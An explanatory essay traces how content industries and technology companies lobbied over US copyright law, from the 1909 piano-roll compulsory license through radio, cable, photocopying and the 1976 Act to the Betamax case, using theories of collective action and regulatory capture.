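# How content industries have lobbied to reshape copyright law around new technology, from piano rolls to AI

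## What copyright controls and how interest groups influence it

Copyright gives the author of a creative work, such as a book, song, film or photograph, control over copying and certain other uses of it for a limited time. Authors can sell that control, so the copyright holder, or rights owner, is often a publisher, record label or film studio. Businesses that make their money from owning or selling creative works make up the content industries. Since the early twentieth century, they have gone to courts and legislatures whenever a new technology copied or delivered their works in a way that lawmakers had not foreseen. The player piano, radio, cable television, the videocassette recorder, file sharing and online video each led to such a fight. The latest is over generative AI, software that produces text, images or music after training on large collections of existing works. The companies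 behind the new technologies have also lobbied, usually for the opposite result.

### Rights, liability and damages

The current American statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, gives rights owners the exclusive rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. "Exclusive" means that anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies. Congress gave some owners broader rights than others. Under section 106 of the Act, as printed in the University of Delaware's *U.S. Code Title 17*, the owner of a musical composition controls public performance in general, while the owner of a sound recording controls performance only by digital audio transmission. An online music service therefore has to license the recording it plays, but an FM station does not. That difference is hard to explain by any theory of music and looks like the result of a bargain.

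Anyone who uses one of these rights without permission is a direct infringer. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. In the United States, judges developed the rules for it because Congress never wrote a standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two doctrines. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it, such as the owner of a venue where musicians play unlicensed songs. Contributory infringement applies to a party that intentionally brings the infringement about. In March 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to infringement.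 Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Secondary liability has been central to much of the history of copyright and technology because it lets a rights owner sue one manufacturer instead of every household that uses its product to infringe.

A plaintiff who wins can collect damages without proving a financial loss. The Act allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 10,000 works, the minimum is $7.5 million and the maximum for willful infringement is $1.5 billion. The jury in *Cox* awarded $1 billion before the Supreme Court threw the verdict out. The risk of such large awards pushes defendants to settle and is why technology companies ask for safe harbors, rules that shield a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

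### Fair use

Fair use is the American rule that some unlicensed uses are lawful. Judges invented it, and the House report on the 1976 Act, which the government's publishing site GovInfo prints beneath the statute, explains that Congress was giving the doctrine express recognition in a statute for the first time. Section 107 mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples. It then tells courts to consider four factors, which a University of Rochester library guide gives in short form:

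1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the original, or on its value.

The statute assigns no weights to the four factors, so two competent lawyers can apply them to the same case and disagree, and nobody knows who is right until a court rules. The fourth factor is especially hard to apply to new technologies. A rights owner can argue that an unlicensed use destroys a market for licenses, but whether that market exists depends partly on whether the law requires a license for that use.

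### Ways of paying for a work

If a use needs permission, the law can arrange payment in several ways. Under a negotiated license, a new service that wants to play a song must ask the owner, who may name any price or refuse. Under a compulsory license, the service can play the song without asking, as long as it pays a rate set by law. Under collective licensing, one organization licenses the works of many owners at once. Extended collective licensing also covers owners who never joined the organization, unless they opt out. A levy is a charge on devices, media or services, such as blank cassettes, and the money goes into a pool for rights owners. Buyers pay the levy even if they never copy anything.

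The choice among these arrangements can matter more than whether anyone must pay. A studio with a famous catalogue benefits from the right to refuse. A songwriter too obscure for large companies to negotiate with individually may be paid only through a collective organization or a levy. A large technology company can afford to negotiate many separate deals, but a start-up trying to compete with it probably cannot.

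### Why small groups win laws

Scholars long assumed that people with a common interest would act together to advance it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that this does not follow, even if everyone is rational and self-interested. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby benefits from the same tariff as one who does. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson explains that if an industry consists of two identical firms, each receives half of whatever its own lobbying wins. With ten members the share is a tenth, and with a million it is a millionth.

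Suppose a hypothetical copyright bill would move $100 million a year from 100 million listeners to five record companies. Each company would gain $20 million and could sensibly spend a few million to get it. Each listener would lose a dollar, too little to justify the time it takes to find out that the bill exists. Large groups can organize if they offer "selective incentives", benefits that only members receive, such as insurance, professional certification or access to unionized jobs. Established groups tend to have such benefits to offer. Consumers and would-be entrants to an industry seldom do, and companies that have not yet been founded may be in the weakest position in a fight over technology.

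George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied similar reasoning to the state, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want four things from government: money, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and control of prices. It usually prefers rules to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. Stigler's best example is state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one, since those trucks did not compete with trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads made longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks.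 The video recorder later put film studios in roughly the same position as the railroads.

"As a rule" is too strong, though. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that businesses often oppose regulation and lose, and that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article. They also repeat the objection that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. Stigler's truck statistics would then be just as consistent with legislatures acting in the public interest.

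Copyright also departs from Stigler's picture because one group's demands tend to provoke opposition from another. In *Grading the Performance of a Legislator*, the law professor Leo Raskind (1992) compared copyright lobbying with tax lobbying. A tax break for timber costs the Treasury money, but rival lobbyists have little reason to object. Copyright royalties pass from one group to another, so the group that would have to pay has a reason to object. When educators asked for the right to make multiple copies for classrooms, publishers opposed them. The typical copyright fight is therefore between organized industries, and the general public is mostly absent. Congress has often told the industries to settle matters among themselves, and the legal scholar Jessica Litman found that most of the wording of the 1976 Act came from such negotiations.

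Even well-funded, organized interest groups need a respectable argument. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled his surprise, while reviewing federal regulations, that industry representatives did not always want to get rid of costly ones. His explanation takes its name from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they closed legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that durable social regulation arises when both kinds of group demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. He added that the commercial interest usually shows in the details of a regulation. For example, bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not on drinking it.

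In copyright debates, struggling novelists and songwriters make the moral case, while the companies that own the catalogues can pay for the lobbying. Technology companies have similar allies in teachers, librarians and readers with disabilities. The label "bootleggers and Baptists" should not be read as an accusation, since the Baptists may have been sincere, and right about alcohol, even though the bootleggers profited.

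### Telling capture from a justified law

Capture means shaping a law or agency to serve an organized interest at the expense of the public or absent competitors. One reply to the charge is that lobbyists tell lawmakers things they need to know. Raskind noted that the copyright committees had little help, chiefly from the Copyright Office, with two legal staffs of about a dozen lawyers, and Congress's technology assessment office. The tax committees could call on the Treasury, the White House and two specialist bodies of Congress. Jukebox operators were therefore the obvious people to ask how a new royalty would affect them. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor who argues for passing fewer technology laws, finds the same dependence in AI policy in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and is more worried by it. Dominant technology companies supply expertise that officials lack, and they have an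 incentive to recommend standards that they already meet and smaller rivals do not. Both observations seem right, since lobbyists can give lawmakers useful information that also favors the lobbyists' own interests.

Another reply is that rights owners may be telling the truth about harm. If copies replace sales, some works that people would have paid for will not get made. Copyright is also supposed to benefit rights owners, because it pays authors so that the public gets more work. Even a law that did this perfectly would enrich publishers. Evidence that an industry wanted a law, lobbied for it and profited from it is therefore not enough to show capture.

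*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, gives a strict definition of regulatory capture, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Regulation is captured only if it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone alleging capture therefore has to state what the public interest required and show that the law departed from it and that the industry caused the departure. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the regulation does net harm to the public, from weak capture, where the public still gains but less than it could have. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer.

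Robert Kastenmeier, the congressman who chaired the House copyright subcommittee during the 1976 revision, used a test that can help judge whether a copyright bill serves the public interest. Raskind reports that Kastenmeier and a staff lawyer required supporters of a new form of protection to show that it fit the principles of existing law, define what it covered and which uses stayed free, analyze its costs and benefits, and identify what it would add to the public domain. A proposal that did not meet the last requirement failed the test. This test suits copyright bills better than the measure Carpenter suggests in an article for ProMarket, which is what Congress intended in its statutes. Carpenter's measure works for an agency that has drifted from its instructions, but it is not much use when the complaint is that lobbyists shaped the statute.

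It counts in favor of a copyright law if someone with no claim to the money has measured a loss and traced it to the new technology, if the remedy is no wider than the loss, or if the payments are shown to reach the people who make the works. It counts against a law if the predicted disaster did not happen in places without the law, if the ban also covers harmless uses, or if only established companies (incumbents) can afford to comply. Carve-outs, which are exemptions written into a bill for one group, are suspicious when they match the groups that lobbied. Raskind quotes another copyright scholar, Ralph Brown, who called one set of exemptions in the 1976 Act a "pork-barrel".

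The cost-benefit requirement is the hardest to meet. Tax officials can estimate what a loophole costs in dollars, but Raskind reported in 1992 that economists had no data showing how efficiently copyright's incentive worked. Without such data, the evidence often supports at most a finding of weak capture, and sometimes not even that.

### Lasting rules and the places to fight them

A copyright rule can be called durable because it stays on the books, because it still governs later technology, or because the parties have stopped fighting over it. A rule can be durable in one of these senses but not the others. In 1984 Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act to stop companies from copying the masks, or stencils, used to make computer chips. A few years later the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor told Kastenmeier's committee that the Act was largely irrelevant, because rivals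 could now produce equivalent chips without copying masks. Industry representatives wrote in to disagree. If Kapor was right, the Act lasted only in the sense that nobody repealed it. Fair use still governs new technology, since judges now apply the 1976 factors to AI, but the parties are still fighting over it.

Yandle argues that rules persist because each comes out of an expensive political struggle, and the winners will defend the result. Technology can still undo the arrangement, sometimes because the protected companies become trapped by their own protection, as Yandle thought had happened to AT&T's telephone monopoly. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should rely on general principles, because statutes written for one technology become outdated and are hard to repeal. The chip law and fair use fit that advice fairly well. But it takes years of litigation to establish what a general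 principle means for a new machine.

Peace is also rare because a side that loses a fight over a technology in one forum can try another: courts, legislatures, government agencies, treaty negotiations or private contracts. A government that has joined a treaty can tell its legislature that a change in the law is now an international obligation. A contract between a label and a platform can impose terms that no statute requires. The music companies that sued Cox in 2018 won before a jury but lost in the Supreme Court in 2026, where no justice voted to keep the verdict. Within two weeks, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress could write a broader standard of liability into the Copyright Act.

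Users can also win in Congress after losing in court. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that running an arcade game on a circuit board could infringe the copyright owner's right of public performance, even though the operator had bought the board. Congress reversed the result the next year, and Raskind credits Kastenmeier with starting the effort without a request from any lobby.

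## Piano rolls, radio, cable television and negotiated statutes, 1905–1976

### The piano roll and the two-cent license

A player piano uses air pressure to sound the notes marked by holes in a moving paper roll. A roll manufacturer bought one copy of the sheet music, used it to place the holes, and cut as many rolls as it could sell. The composer and the music publisher earned the price of that one copy. By 1902 Americans owned 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos, and factories were making at least a million rolls a year. Publishers claimed that a roll was a copy of the song and that their existing copyright covered it. A federal court in Massachusetts had rejected that argument in 1888, but the Supreme Court had not yet ruled.

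The publishers' strongest argument was that they wanted a share of the money and did not want to stop the machines. Edwin Ashdown, a British music publisher, made this argument to a House of Lords committee in 1899, and is quoted in Copyhype (2011), a blog that defends the content industries' record on new technology. Roll makers paid for paper and wood, and it is hard to see why they should not have paid for the music too.

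To gain an advantage over its rivals, the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, promised publishers royalties on rolls in return for the exclusive right to make rolls of their songs. The contracts would take effect if a court or Congress decided that publishers owned that right. Aeolian also agreed to pay for a test case, in which the White-Smith Music Publishing Company of Boston sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". If White-Smith won, Aeolian's competitors could lose access to much of the new popular music.

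While the case was in the courts, the same fight began in Congress, as Litman (1989) describes in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*. The Senate's patent committee thought it improper to authorize a conference of private interests to rewrite copyright law, but let Herbert Putnam, the Librarian of Congress, know that he could call one on his own initiative. Putnam invited authors, artists, publishers, libraries and printers' unions to a series of meetings in 1905 and 1906. He did not invite the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or motion pictures, although one man from the phonograph business heard about the meetings and attended anyway. The resulting bill gave copyright owners the exclusive right to make or sell any device that reproduced their music in sound.

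In Yandle's terms, John Philip Sousa, the bandleader and composer of marches, was the Baptist to Aeolian's bootlegger. Speaking for the bill at a hearing in June 1906, he said that any phonograph company's catalogue listed between 20 and 100 of his pieces and that he had never received a penny for them. He also complained of "these infernal machines" and predicted that people would stop singing and evolution would do away with their vocal cords, a prediction writers often quote to show that artists panic about technology. When Senator Reed Smoot asked whether a royalty would make people use the machines less, Sousa said he did not think so, though it would "reduce two wrongs to one." In a magazine article about the bill, quoted in Musicology Now, he said openly that he was arguing for both "fair play to music" and "fair play to musicians."

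The excluded companies attacked both the bill and the way its sponsors had written it. G. Howlett Davis, an inventor with some 27 patents on self-playing instruments, called the alliance a "monopolistic octopus" with Aeolian as its head. Representative Frank Currier then asked Davis whether he would object to a reasonable royalty if every company could use a song on the same terms. Davis said that, with some conditions, he would not object to this arrangement, which became the settlement almost three years later.

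The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in February 1908. Justice William Day (1908), in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation." Even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a musician reads a score, so Day treated it as part of a machine. He conceded that manufacturers might be using music for which they paid nothing, but considered that a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred reluctantly, writing that the result gave copyright less scope than its purpose seemed to demand. The reasoning applied equally to phonograph records. The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) called the ruling very important to record makers, who had ignored the suit when it began.

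*From Player Piano to Generative AI* (Lind and Holz, 2026) argues that courts were wrong to treat rolls and records as machinery when they embodied human expression. That seems right as policy, but Day's opinion is easier to defend as a reading of the statute then in force. The statute set penalties for each infringing "sheet" and required owners to print a copyright notice on a visible part of the music. Congress had also amended it several times after the 1888 decision without mentioning rolls.

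The roll makers had won, but Congress could undo their victory. By the 1908 hearings it was considering four competing versions of the disputed clause. According to Litman, a representative of popular songwriters proposed that songwriters, publishers and manufacturers meet, and Currier, by then chairman of the House committee, assured them that a bill they agreed on would pass. The result was the compulsory license in the Copyright Act of 1909. Songwriters and publishers gained the right to control mechanical copies of their music. But once they let one company make a roll or record of a song, every other company could make its own for two cents a copy, so Aeolian could no longer buy exclusive rights. The Act also exempted music played on coin-operated machines, because penny arcades seemed to help sell sheet music. Jukebox owners later used that exemption to play songs for decades without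 paying.

Congress left the royalty rate at two cents until 1978. The official consumer price index begins in 1913 at 9.9 and reached 65.2 in 1978, so prices were about 6.6 times as high. The royalty would have had to rise to about 13 cents to keep its 1913 buying power, so it had lost about 85 percent of its value. The new rate was 2.75 cents or half a cent a minute, whichever was more. The statutory rate also tends to work as a ceiling, since publishers may accept less but a record company has little reason to pay more when it can use the license instead.

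Adjusting the two-cent royalty for inflation overstates the songwriters' loss. Sousa put the price of a disc at $1.50 in 1906, so two cents would have been 1.3 percent of it. In the late 1970s an album listed at around $8 and might hold ten songs, so two cents was about 2.5 percent of the price per song. Recorded music had become so much cheaper in real terms that the songwriter's share of the price rose even as the royalty's real value fell.

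The license lasted better than the rate. It has covered rolls, shellac discs, vinyl and tape because it refers to mechanical reproduction in general. It probably also served the public in 1909 by keeping one company from monopolizing popular music. On the evidence, the license is a poor example of regulatory capture, even though the industries wrote it.

### Radio, ASCAP and BMI

The 1909 Act also gave songwriters and publishers a right over public performances for profit. Songwriters could not monitor every dance hall themselves, so in 1914 composers and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), a collective licensing organization. It sold blanket licenses, which let a business play anything in the ASCAP repertory for a set fee. Movie theaters paid ten cents a seat each year. According to Litman, ASCAP offered businesses licenses, monitored those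 that refused, and then sued them, usually successfully.

Commercial radio began in 1920, and ASCAP was soon demanding royalties from stations. The broadcasters argued that music reaching people in their own homes was not a public performance, and that a program listeners heard for free was not for profit. Most judges disagreed on both points. The stations then asked Congress to exempt them or abolish ASCAP. At Senate hearings in 1924, as Copyhype recounts, their side predicted that royalties would end radio, much as rights owners have predicted ruin from new technology. Congress passed no exemption, and the prediction proved badly wrong. The share of households with a radio rose from about one in five in 1926 to two in three within ten years.

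For the next fifteen years each side could block the other's bills but could not pass its own. In 1925 House members sponsored a new round of negotiations and insisted that broadcasters take part. The broadcasters quarreled with ASCAP at an early meeting and walked out. The other industries then drafted a bill without accommodating the broadcasters. Broadcasters and their allies fought it for years and loaded it with amendments in the House. It died in the Senate in 1931 during an unrelated filibuster. A few years later the State Department helped draft a bill that broadcasters could accept. It passed the Senate, but authors, publishers and film studios helped defeat it in the House.

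The broadcasters had more success when they set up a competitor. In 1939, facing an ASCAP demand for much higher fees, they founded Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) to license songs of its own. ASCAP had admitted few writers of country music and blues, so BMI could sign them. When the old contracts ran out at the end of 1940, most stations stopped playing ASCAP songs and switched to BMI's catalogue and old songs no longer under copyright, notably those of Stephen Foster. ASCAP's music stayed off the major networks for most of 1941 and returned at lower rates than before.

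Meanwhile, the Justice Department had sued ASCAP under the antitrust laws. ASCAP settled the case in March 1941 with a consent decree, agreeing to let its members license their songs directly, treat similar customers alike, and give stations the option of paying only for programs that used its music. BMI accepted a decree too. A 1950 revision let a federal court set a reasonable ASCAP fee when the parties could not agree. Songwriters could still license their songs collectively, but ASCAP could no longer set fees on its own. The Justice Department reviewed the decrees and left them in place in January 2021, and both sides still go to court over the fees.

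### Why record companies got nothing from radio

Stations came to pay for the songs they broadcast but not for the recordings, which had no federal copyright until 1972. Rosenblatt and Singer show in *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* that many groups had a reason to keep it that way. Songwriters and music publishers did not want to share royalties with record companies or performers. Jukebox makers did not want another expense. The musicians' union feared that a royalty fixed by law would weaken its bargaining position, and was divided between members who made records and members who did not. Record companies and performers could not agree on who should own any new right.

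Record companies tried printing restrictions on broadcasting on their labels. In 1940 a federal appeals court in New York held that a station that had bought a Paul Whiteman record could broadcast it despite the label. After that the companies needed Congress to act, but the stations were strong there because every member had broadcasters at home and needed them at election time.

The broadcasters also had a decent argument that airplay sells records. Record executives had made the same argument. Copyhype quotes Otto Heinemann, whose company ran Okeh Records, saying in 1923 that there was "no doubt about it at all." Copyhype also cites work by the economist Stan Liebowitz showing that record sales fell when radio arrived. These claims can both be true, because playing a record may increase its sales even if the existence of radio leads people to buy fewer records overall. The broadcasters'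 argument explains why labels competed for airplay, but it does not show that labels as a group gained from letting stations play their records for free.

In 1971 Congress gave new recordings protection against unauthorized copying, effective the following year. This hurt record pirates but cost broadcasters nothing, whereas a performance royalty would have cost them a good deal. Patry (1994) reports in *Copyright Law and Practice* that a Senate subcommittee added such a royalty to the copyright revision bill in 1969, as a compulsory license, and that the Senate removed it in 1974 because it threatened the whole bill. The 1976 Act left radio exempt. This episode fits the theory of small, organized groups well, although the record companies, which lost, were also a small, organized group. They were asking for a new royalty, which broadcasters only had to block.

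### Cable television

Cable television began as a shared antenna for towns where hills blocked broadcast signals. A company would build a tower, amplify the signals it received and send them by wire to people's houses for a monthly fee. Film studios had licensed their films to the broadcast stations, but the cable companies paid them nothing. United Artists sued Fortnightly, which ran cable systems in West Virginia. To win, the studio had to show that Fortnightly "performed" the studio's films.

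In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a cable system did not "perform" the programs it carried and so did not infringe their copyrights. The Court reasoned that broadcasters perform programs, viewers do not, and a cable system does roughly what a viewer's own antenna does. That comparison was sensible for a system that picked up signals from a hilltop tower. The Court applied the same rule in *Teleprompter v. CBS* (1974), although the comparison was much less sensible for systems that used microwave relays to import stations from distant cities that no household antenna could receive.

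Cable operators had won twice in court, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had responded to *Fortnightly* by severely restricting the import of distant signals. The studios wanted Congress to make cable pay, the operators wanted to know which signals they could carry and at what price, and each side could hold up a bill. According to Patry, the dispute had already wrecked one attempt at revision. In 1967 the House could pass a copyright bill only after deleting every reference to cable, and from 1968 to 1972 work on revision nearly stopped. The *Teleprompter* decision got it moving again. In 1976 the film companies and cable systems submitted to the House a compromise that became the basis of section 111 of the new Act.

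Section 111 made cable transmission a performance but gave operators a compulsory license. Carrying local stations cost almost nothing extra. The fee for distant stations depended on how many an operator carried, with each independent station counting as one "distant signal equivalent" and each network or educational station as a quarter. Under the original rates, a large system paid 0.675 percent of its receipts from basic service for the first equivalent, 0.425 percent for each of the next three, and 0.2 percent for each one after that. A system with $1 million in receipts and three distant independents would owe 1.525 percent, or $15,250. Smaller systems paid less. A new agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, divided the money among copyright owners and could adjust the rates.

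The distinction between local and distant stations reflected how films are sold to television. A station pays for a film according to its local audience, so cable carriage within that area adds few viewers who were not already included in the price. Carrying the station into another city does add viewers, and can spoil the sale of the same film there. The remedy therefore matched the plausible loss more closely than most of the Act did. But it covered only the parties who negotiated it, and satellite carriers and owners of home satellite dishes later needed a license of their own. Litman describes how a House subcommittee kept scheduling votes and canceling them until the television networks and satellite companies struck a deal in July 1988.

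### Photocopying

Photocopiers raised the same question for publishers of scientific journals. Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher in Baltimore, sued the United States in 1968 because the National Institutes of Health library and the National Library of Medicine were copying articles from its journals for researchers. The libraries usually limited each request to one copy of an article, but they handled many requests. The publisher argued that every copy replaced a possible sale or license. The libraries answered that scientists had long copied articles for their own work and that medicine would suffer if the copying stopped.

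A trial judge sided with the publisher. In 1973 the Court of Claims reversed that decision by four votes to three and held that the copying was fair use. The majority thought the publisher had not proved that it was losing money, while the harm to medical research from banning the copying seemed clear. It urged Congress to find a better answer. In 1975 the Supreme Court, with one justice not taking part, split four to four. The tie left the lower court's judgment standing but set no precedent, so after seven years of litigation libraries elsewhere still did not know what the law was.

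In 1974, Congress created an expert commission, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), to study photocopying and computers. The 1976 Act let libraries make single copies for patrons but prohibited "systematic" copying, though libraries could still borrow from one another as long as this did not replace subscriptions. CONTU interpreted this to mean that a library could request up to five copies a year from the last five years of any one journal, a limit that parties on both sides found acceptable. The commission's final report, in 1978, also recommended copyright for computer programs, and Congress adopted its wording in 1980. Litman treats the software amendment as the one notable exception to the rule that the affected industries negotiate copyright revisions.

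Publishers and some of their customers set up the Copyright Clearance Center to handle copying beyond those limits. It opened in 1978, when the new Act took effect. At first, journals printed a price at the foot of each article, and users reported their copies and paid. The Center later sold annual licenses to whole companies. It also changed fair use. When publishers sued Texaco for copying journal articles for its scientists, a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 1994, partly because Texaco could have bought a license through the Center. Williams & Wilkins had lost because it had not proved harm, but the availability of licenses now helped publishers prove it. This is again the circular problem with the fourth fair use factor, although the Center did remove the practical objection that nobody could ask thousands of publishers for permission.

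### Who wrote the 1976 Act

Congress authorized a full study of copyright law in 1955 and passed the new Act in 1976. Litman (1987), in *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History*, traced most of the Act's wording to negotiations among the affected groups, in meetings that Congress and the Copyright Office designed and supervised. Sometimes the groups agreed on words but disagreed about what they meant. Members of Congress enacted compromises that they doubted were wise, because they thought compromise was the best available solution in copyright.

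In her 1989 article, Litman drew a general theory from this and from the earlier conferences. The 1909 Act had listed specific rights for specific kinds of work, so courts had to decide whether showing a film was a "performance" or projecting it made a "copy". To avoid this, the negotiators of the 1976 Act gave copyright owners broad rights that would cover uses nobody had yet invented, and gave each group of users at the negotiations a narrow exception fitted to its current business. A new technology would therefore automatically fall under the rights and outside the exceptions. This happened with the home video recorder, which went on sale in the United States the year before the Act passed.

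Negotiators kept neglecting absent groups, even though such groups could block their bills, as the roll makers and broadcasters had. Litman argues that this happened because each concession depended on others. Authors would give something to film producers only if printers gave something to authors, and printers wanted something from publishers. Nobody could reopen such a bargain for a party that was not there to offer anything in return. Companies already in a market also tended to regard newcomers as poachers. Industries that did not exist yet were the easiest to ignore because they could not threaten to lobby.

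The early record supports her. The piano roll, phonograph and broadcasting companies all did badly in drafts they had no part in. When film producers and theater owners negotiated an amendment in 1912 without novelists or their publishers, they sharply reduced the damages that a film company could owe for infringing a novel or other nondramatic work. Ignorance of the future does not fully explain these results, either. In December 1906, Richard Bowker told Congress in *Memorandum on the bill to secure intellectual property* (Bowker, 1906) that inventors were already developing ways to deliver music without any roll or disc. But Bowker was an officer of an authors' copyright league arguing for wider rights, and the people with a reason to predict new technologies were often the ones who wanted to be paid for their use.

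Other accounts attribute more of the 1976 Act to the Copyright Office, which commissioned more than 30 expert studies, issued its own recommendations in 1961 and produced a draft bill in 1963. Barbara Ringer, who held several senior posts there and became its head, the Register of Copyrights, in 1973, was central to the work. *A Brief History of Copyright Revision* (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that she drafted about three-quarters of the text. If that is right, it is misleading to say that lobbyists wrote the law.

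Committee members also had some control over the bill and could do more than ratify private deals. Patry, who was counsel to the House copyright subcommittee when he wrote, records that the subcommittee met 51 times in closed session in 1966 and completely rewrote the cable section. In 1976 it spent another 22 days on changes, and the House version of the bill named multiple copies for classroom use as a possible fair use. But the 1966 cable section did not survive, and its replacement came from the cable and film companies.

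According to Tushnet's notes on the *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*, held in April 2026, Berkeley law professor Peter Menell described a long and careful process that left a reasonable balance. Hollywood did not get everything it wanted. Radio stations avoided a royalty for recordings, cable operators did well, jukebox owners got a favorable rate, and libraries and teachers got about half of what they had hoped for. Tushnet adds that this is pretty much Litman's account in a different frame, since the balance was among groups that had organized and shown up. That seems right, because the law could satisfy those groups without treating anyone else fairly.

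Litman, on the same panel, conceded part of the point about drafting. By her account, the Copyright Office first tried to work out what would be wise, more or less insulated from copyright lawyers, who hated the result. The Office then started again and encouraged the groups to negotiate, while mostly keeping control of the drafting in the early years. Ringer may therefore well have written most of the sentences, but it is unclear who decided what they would say.

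*The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different* (Band, 2026) compares what the Copyright Office proposed with what Congress passed for three provisions, and Patry's history supplies other examples.

| Issue | What the Copyright Office first proposed | What Congress enacted in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' right to recover rights they had sold | Automatic return after 25 years (1963 draft) | Possible after 35 years, if the author follows a complicated procedure |
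| Statutory damages | At most $10,000 for all the works in a lawsuit (1961) | Up to $10,000 for each work, or $50,000 if willful |
| Fair use | Four factors for judges to weigh (1963 draft) | The same four factors, slightly reworded, with examples |
| Compulsory license for records | Abolish it (1961) | Kept, at a higher rate |
| Jukeboxes | End the exemption, or at least charge reasonable fees (1961) | A compulsory license |

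The Office lost on most of the points where organized groups had money at stake. Publishers weakened the plan to return rights to authors. Copyright lawyers lobbied fiercely for damages per work and got them. Music publishers and record companies united to defend the compulsory license for records against a proposal to abolish it, though they still disagreed about the rate. The Office's clearest success was on fair use, which it had at one stage considered not addressing. Band cites two law professors who think Ringer wrote the four factors herself.

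This comparison covers only a handful of provisions in a very long statute, and critics of the Act picked some of them. Still, it suggests a modest amendment to Litman's theory, which is that organized groups controlled the terms of payment, while experts had more influence over general principles, where it was hard to predict how much any one group would lose. Fair use became the main protection for people who had not taken part in the negotiations, which is an argument for including someone who doesn't represent an industry.

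Taking part in the negotiations did not guarantee that a group would keep what it had won, either. Authors bargained in 1965 for the right to recover their work, and the parties kept to that agreement for the remaining 11 years of the revision. After the Act took effect, music publishers argued that they could still collect a share of the royalties from existing recordings of a song after the songwriter's heirs had taken the rights back, citing an exception for adaptations made before the rights were returned. In *Mills Music v. Snyder* (1985) the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Litman told the 2026 symposium that the negotiators' promises to one another had never been binding, and that the job of keeping them had often passed to other people.

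## Home taping and the video recorder, 1976–1999

In November 1975 Sony began selling the Betamax, a videocassette recorder (VCR) that could tape television programs off the air. The next year Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a federal court in Los Angeles. They also named one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, as a defendant, but he was a client of their law firm and they asked for nothing from him. They asked the court to order Sony to pay damages, hand over its profits, and either stop selling the machine or make it unable to record copyrighted programs.

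### Whether Sony was liable for its customers' copying

Universal argued that viewers who taped its programs were infringing its copyright, and that Sony was liable because it sold the Betamax knowing buyers would use it this way. Sony had advertised the machine for recording "favorite shows" and "classic movies". The studios relied mainly on a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court held the producer of an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur* liable for selling it to distributors, who then arranged the screenings.

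The trial court ruled for Sony in 1979. Two years later an appeals court reversed, reasoning that taping a program just to watch it was not a "productive" use and so could not be fair use. It suggested that Sony might keep selling the machine and pay a royalty.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison with *Ben-Hur* because that producer had supplied the infringing work, while Sony supplied only a machine and the studios themselves broadcast the programs. He drew instead on patent law, which lets a company sell an ordinary product that some buyers use to infringe a patent, as long as the product also has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise a patent owner could control the sale of goods it had not invented. The majority applied the same rule to copying equipment,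 holding that selling it is not contributory infringement if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

This test favors manufacturers because it depends on what a machine can do, not on what most people do with it. The majority declined to say how much lawful use would be enough, because it thought time-shifting with the Betamax clearly was. Time-shifting means recording a program, watching it once later and then erasing it.

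Some time-shifting was lawful because the copyright owners did not mind. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to home taping. Fred Rogers, who made the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, called it a real service to families. A Los Angeles public television station published a guide that permitted at least some taping of 62 of its 107 programs. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10 percent of television programming, and Stevens did not think they should control a machine that other copyright owners might welcome.

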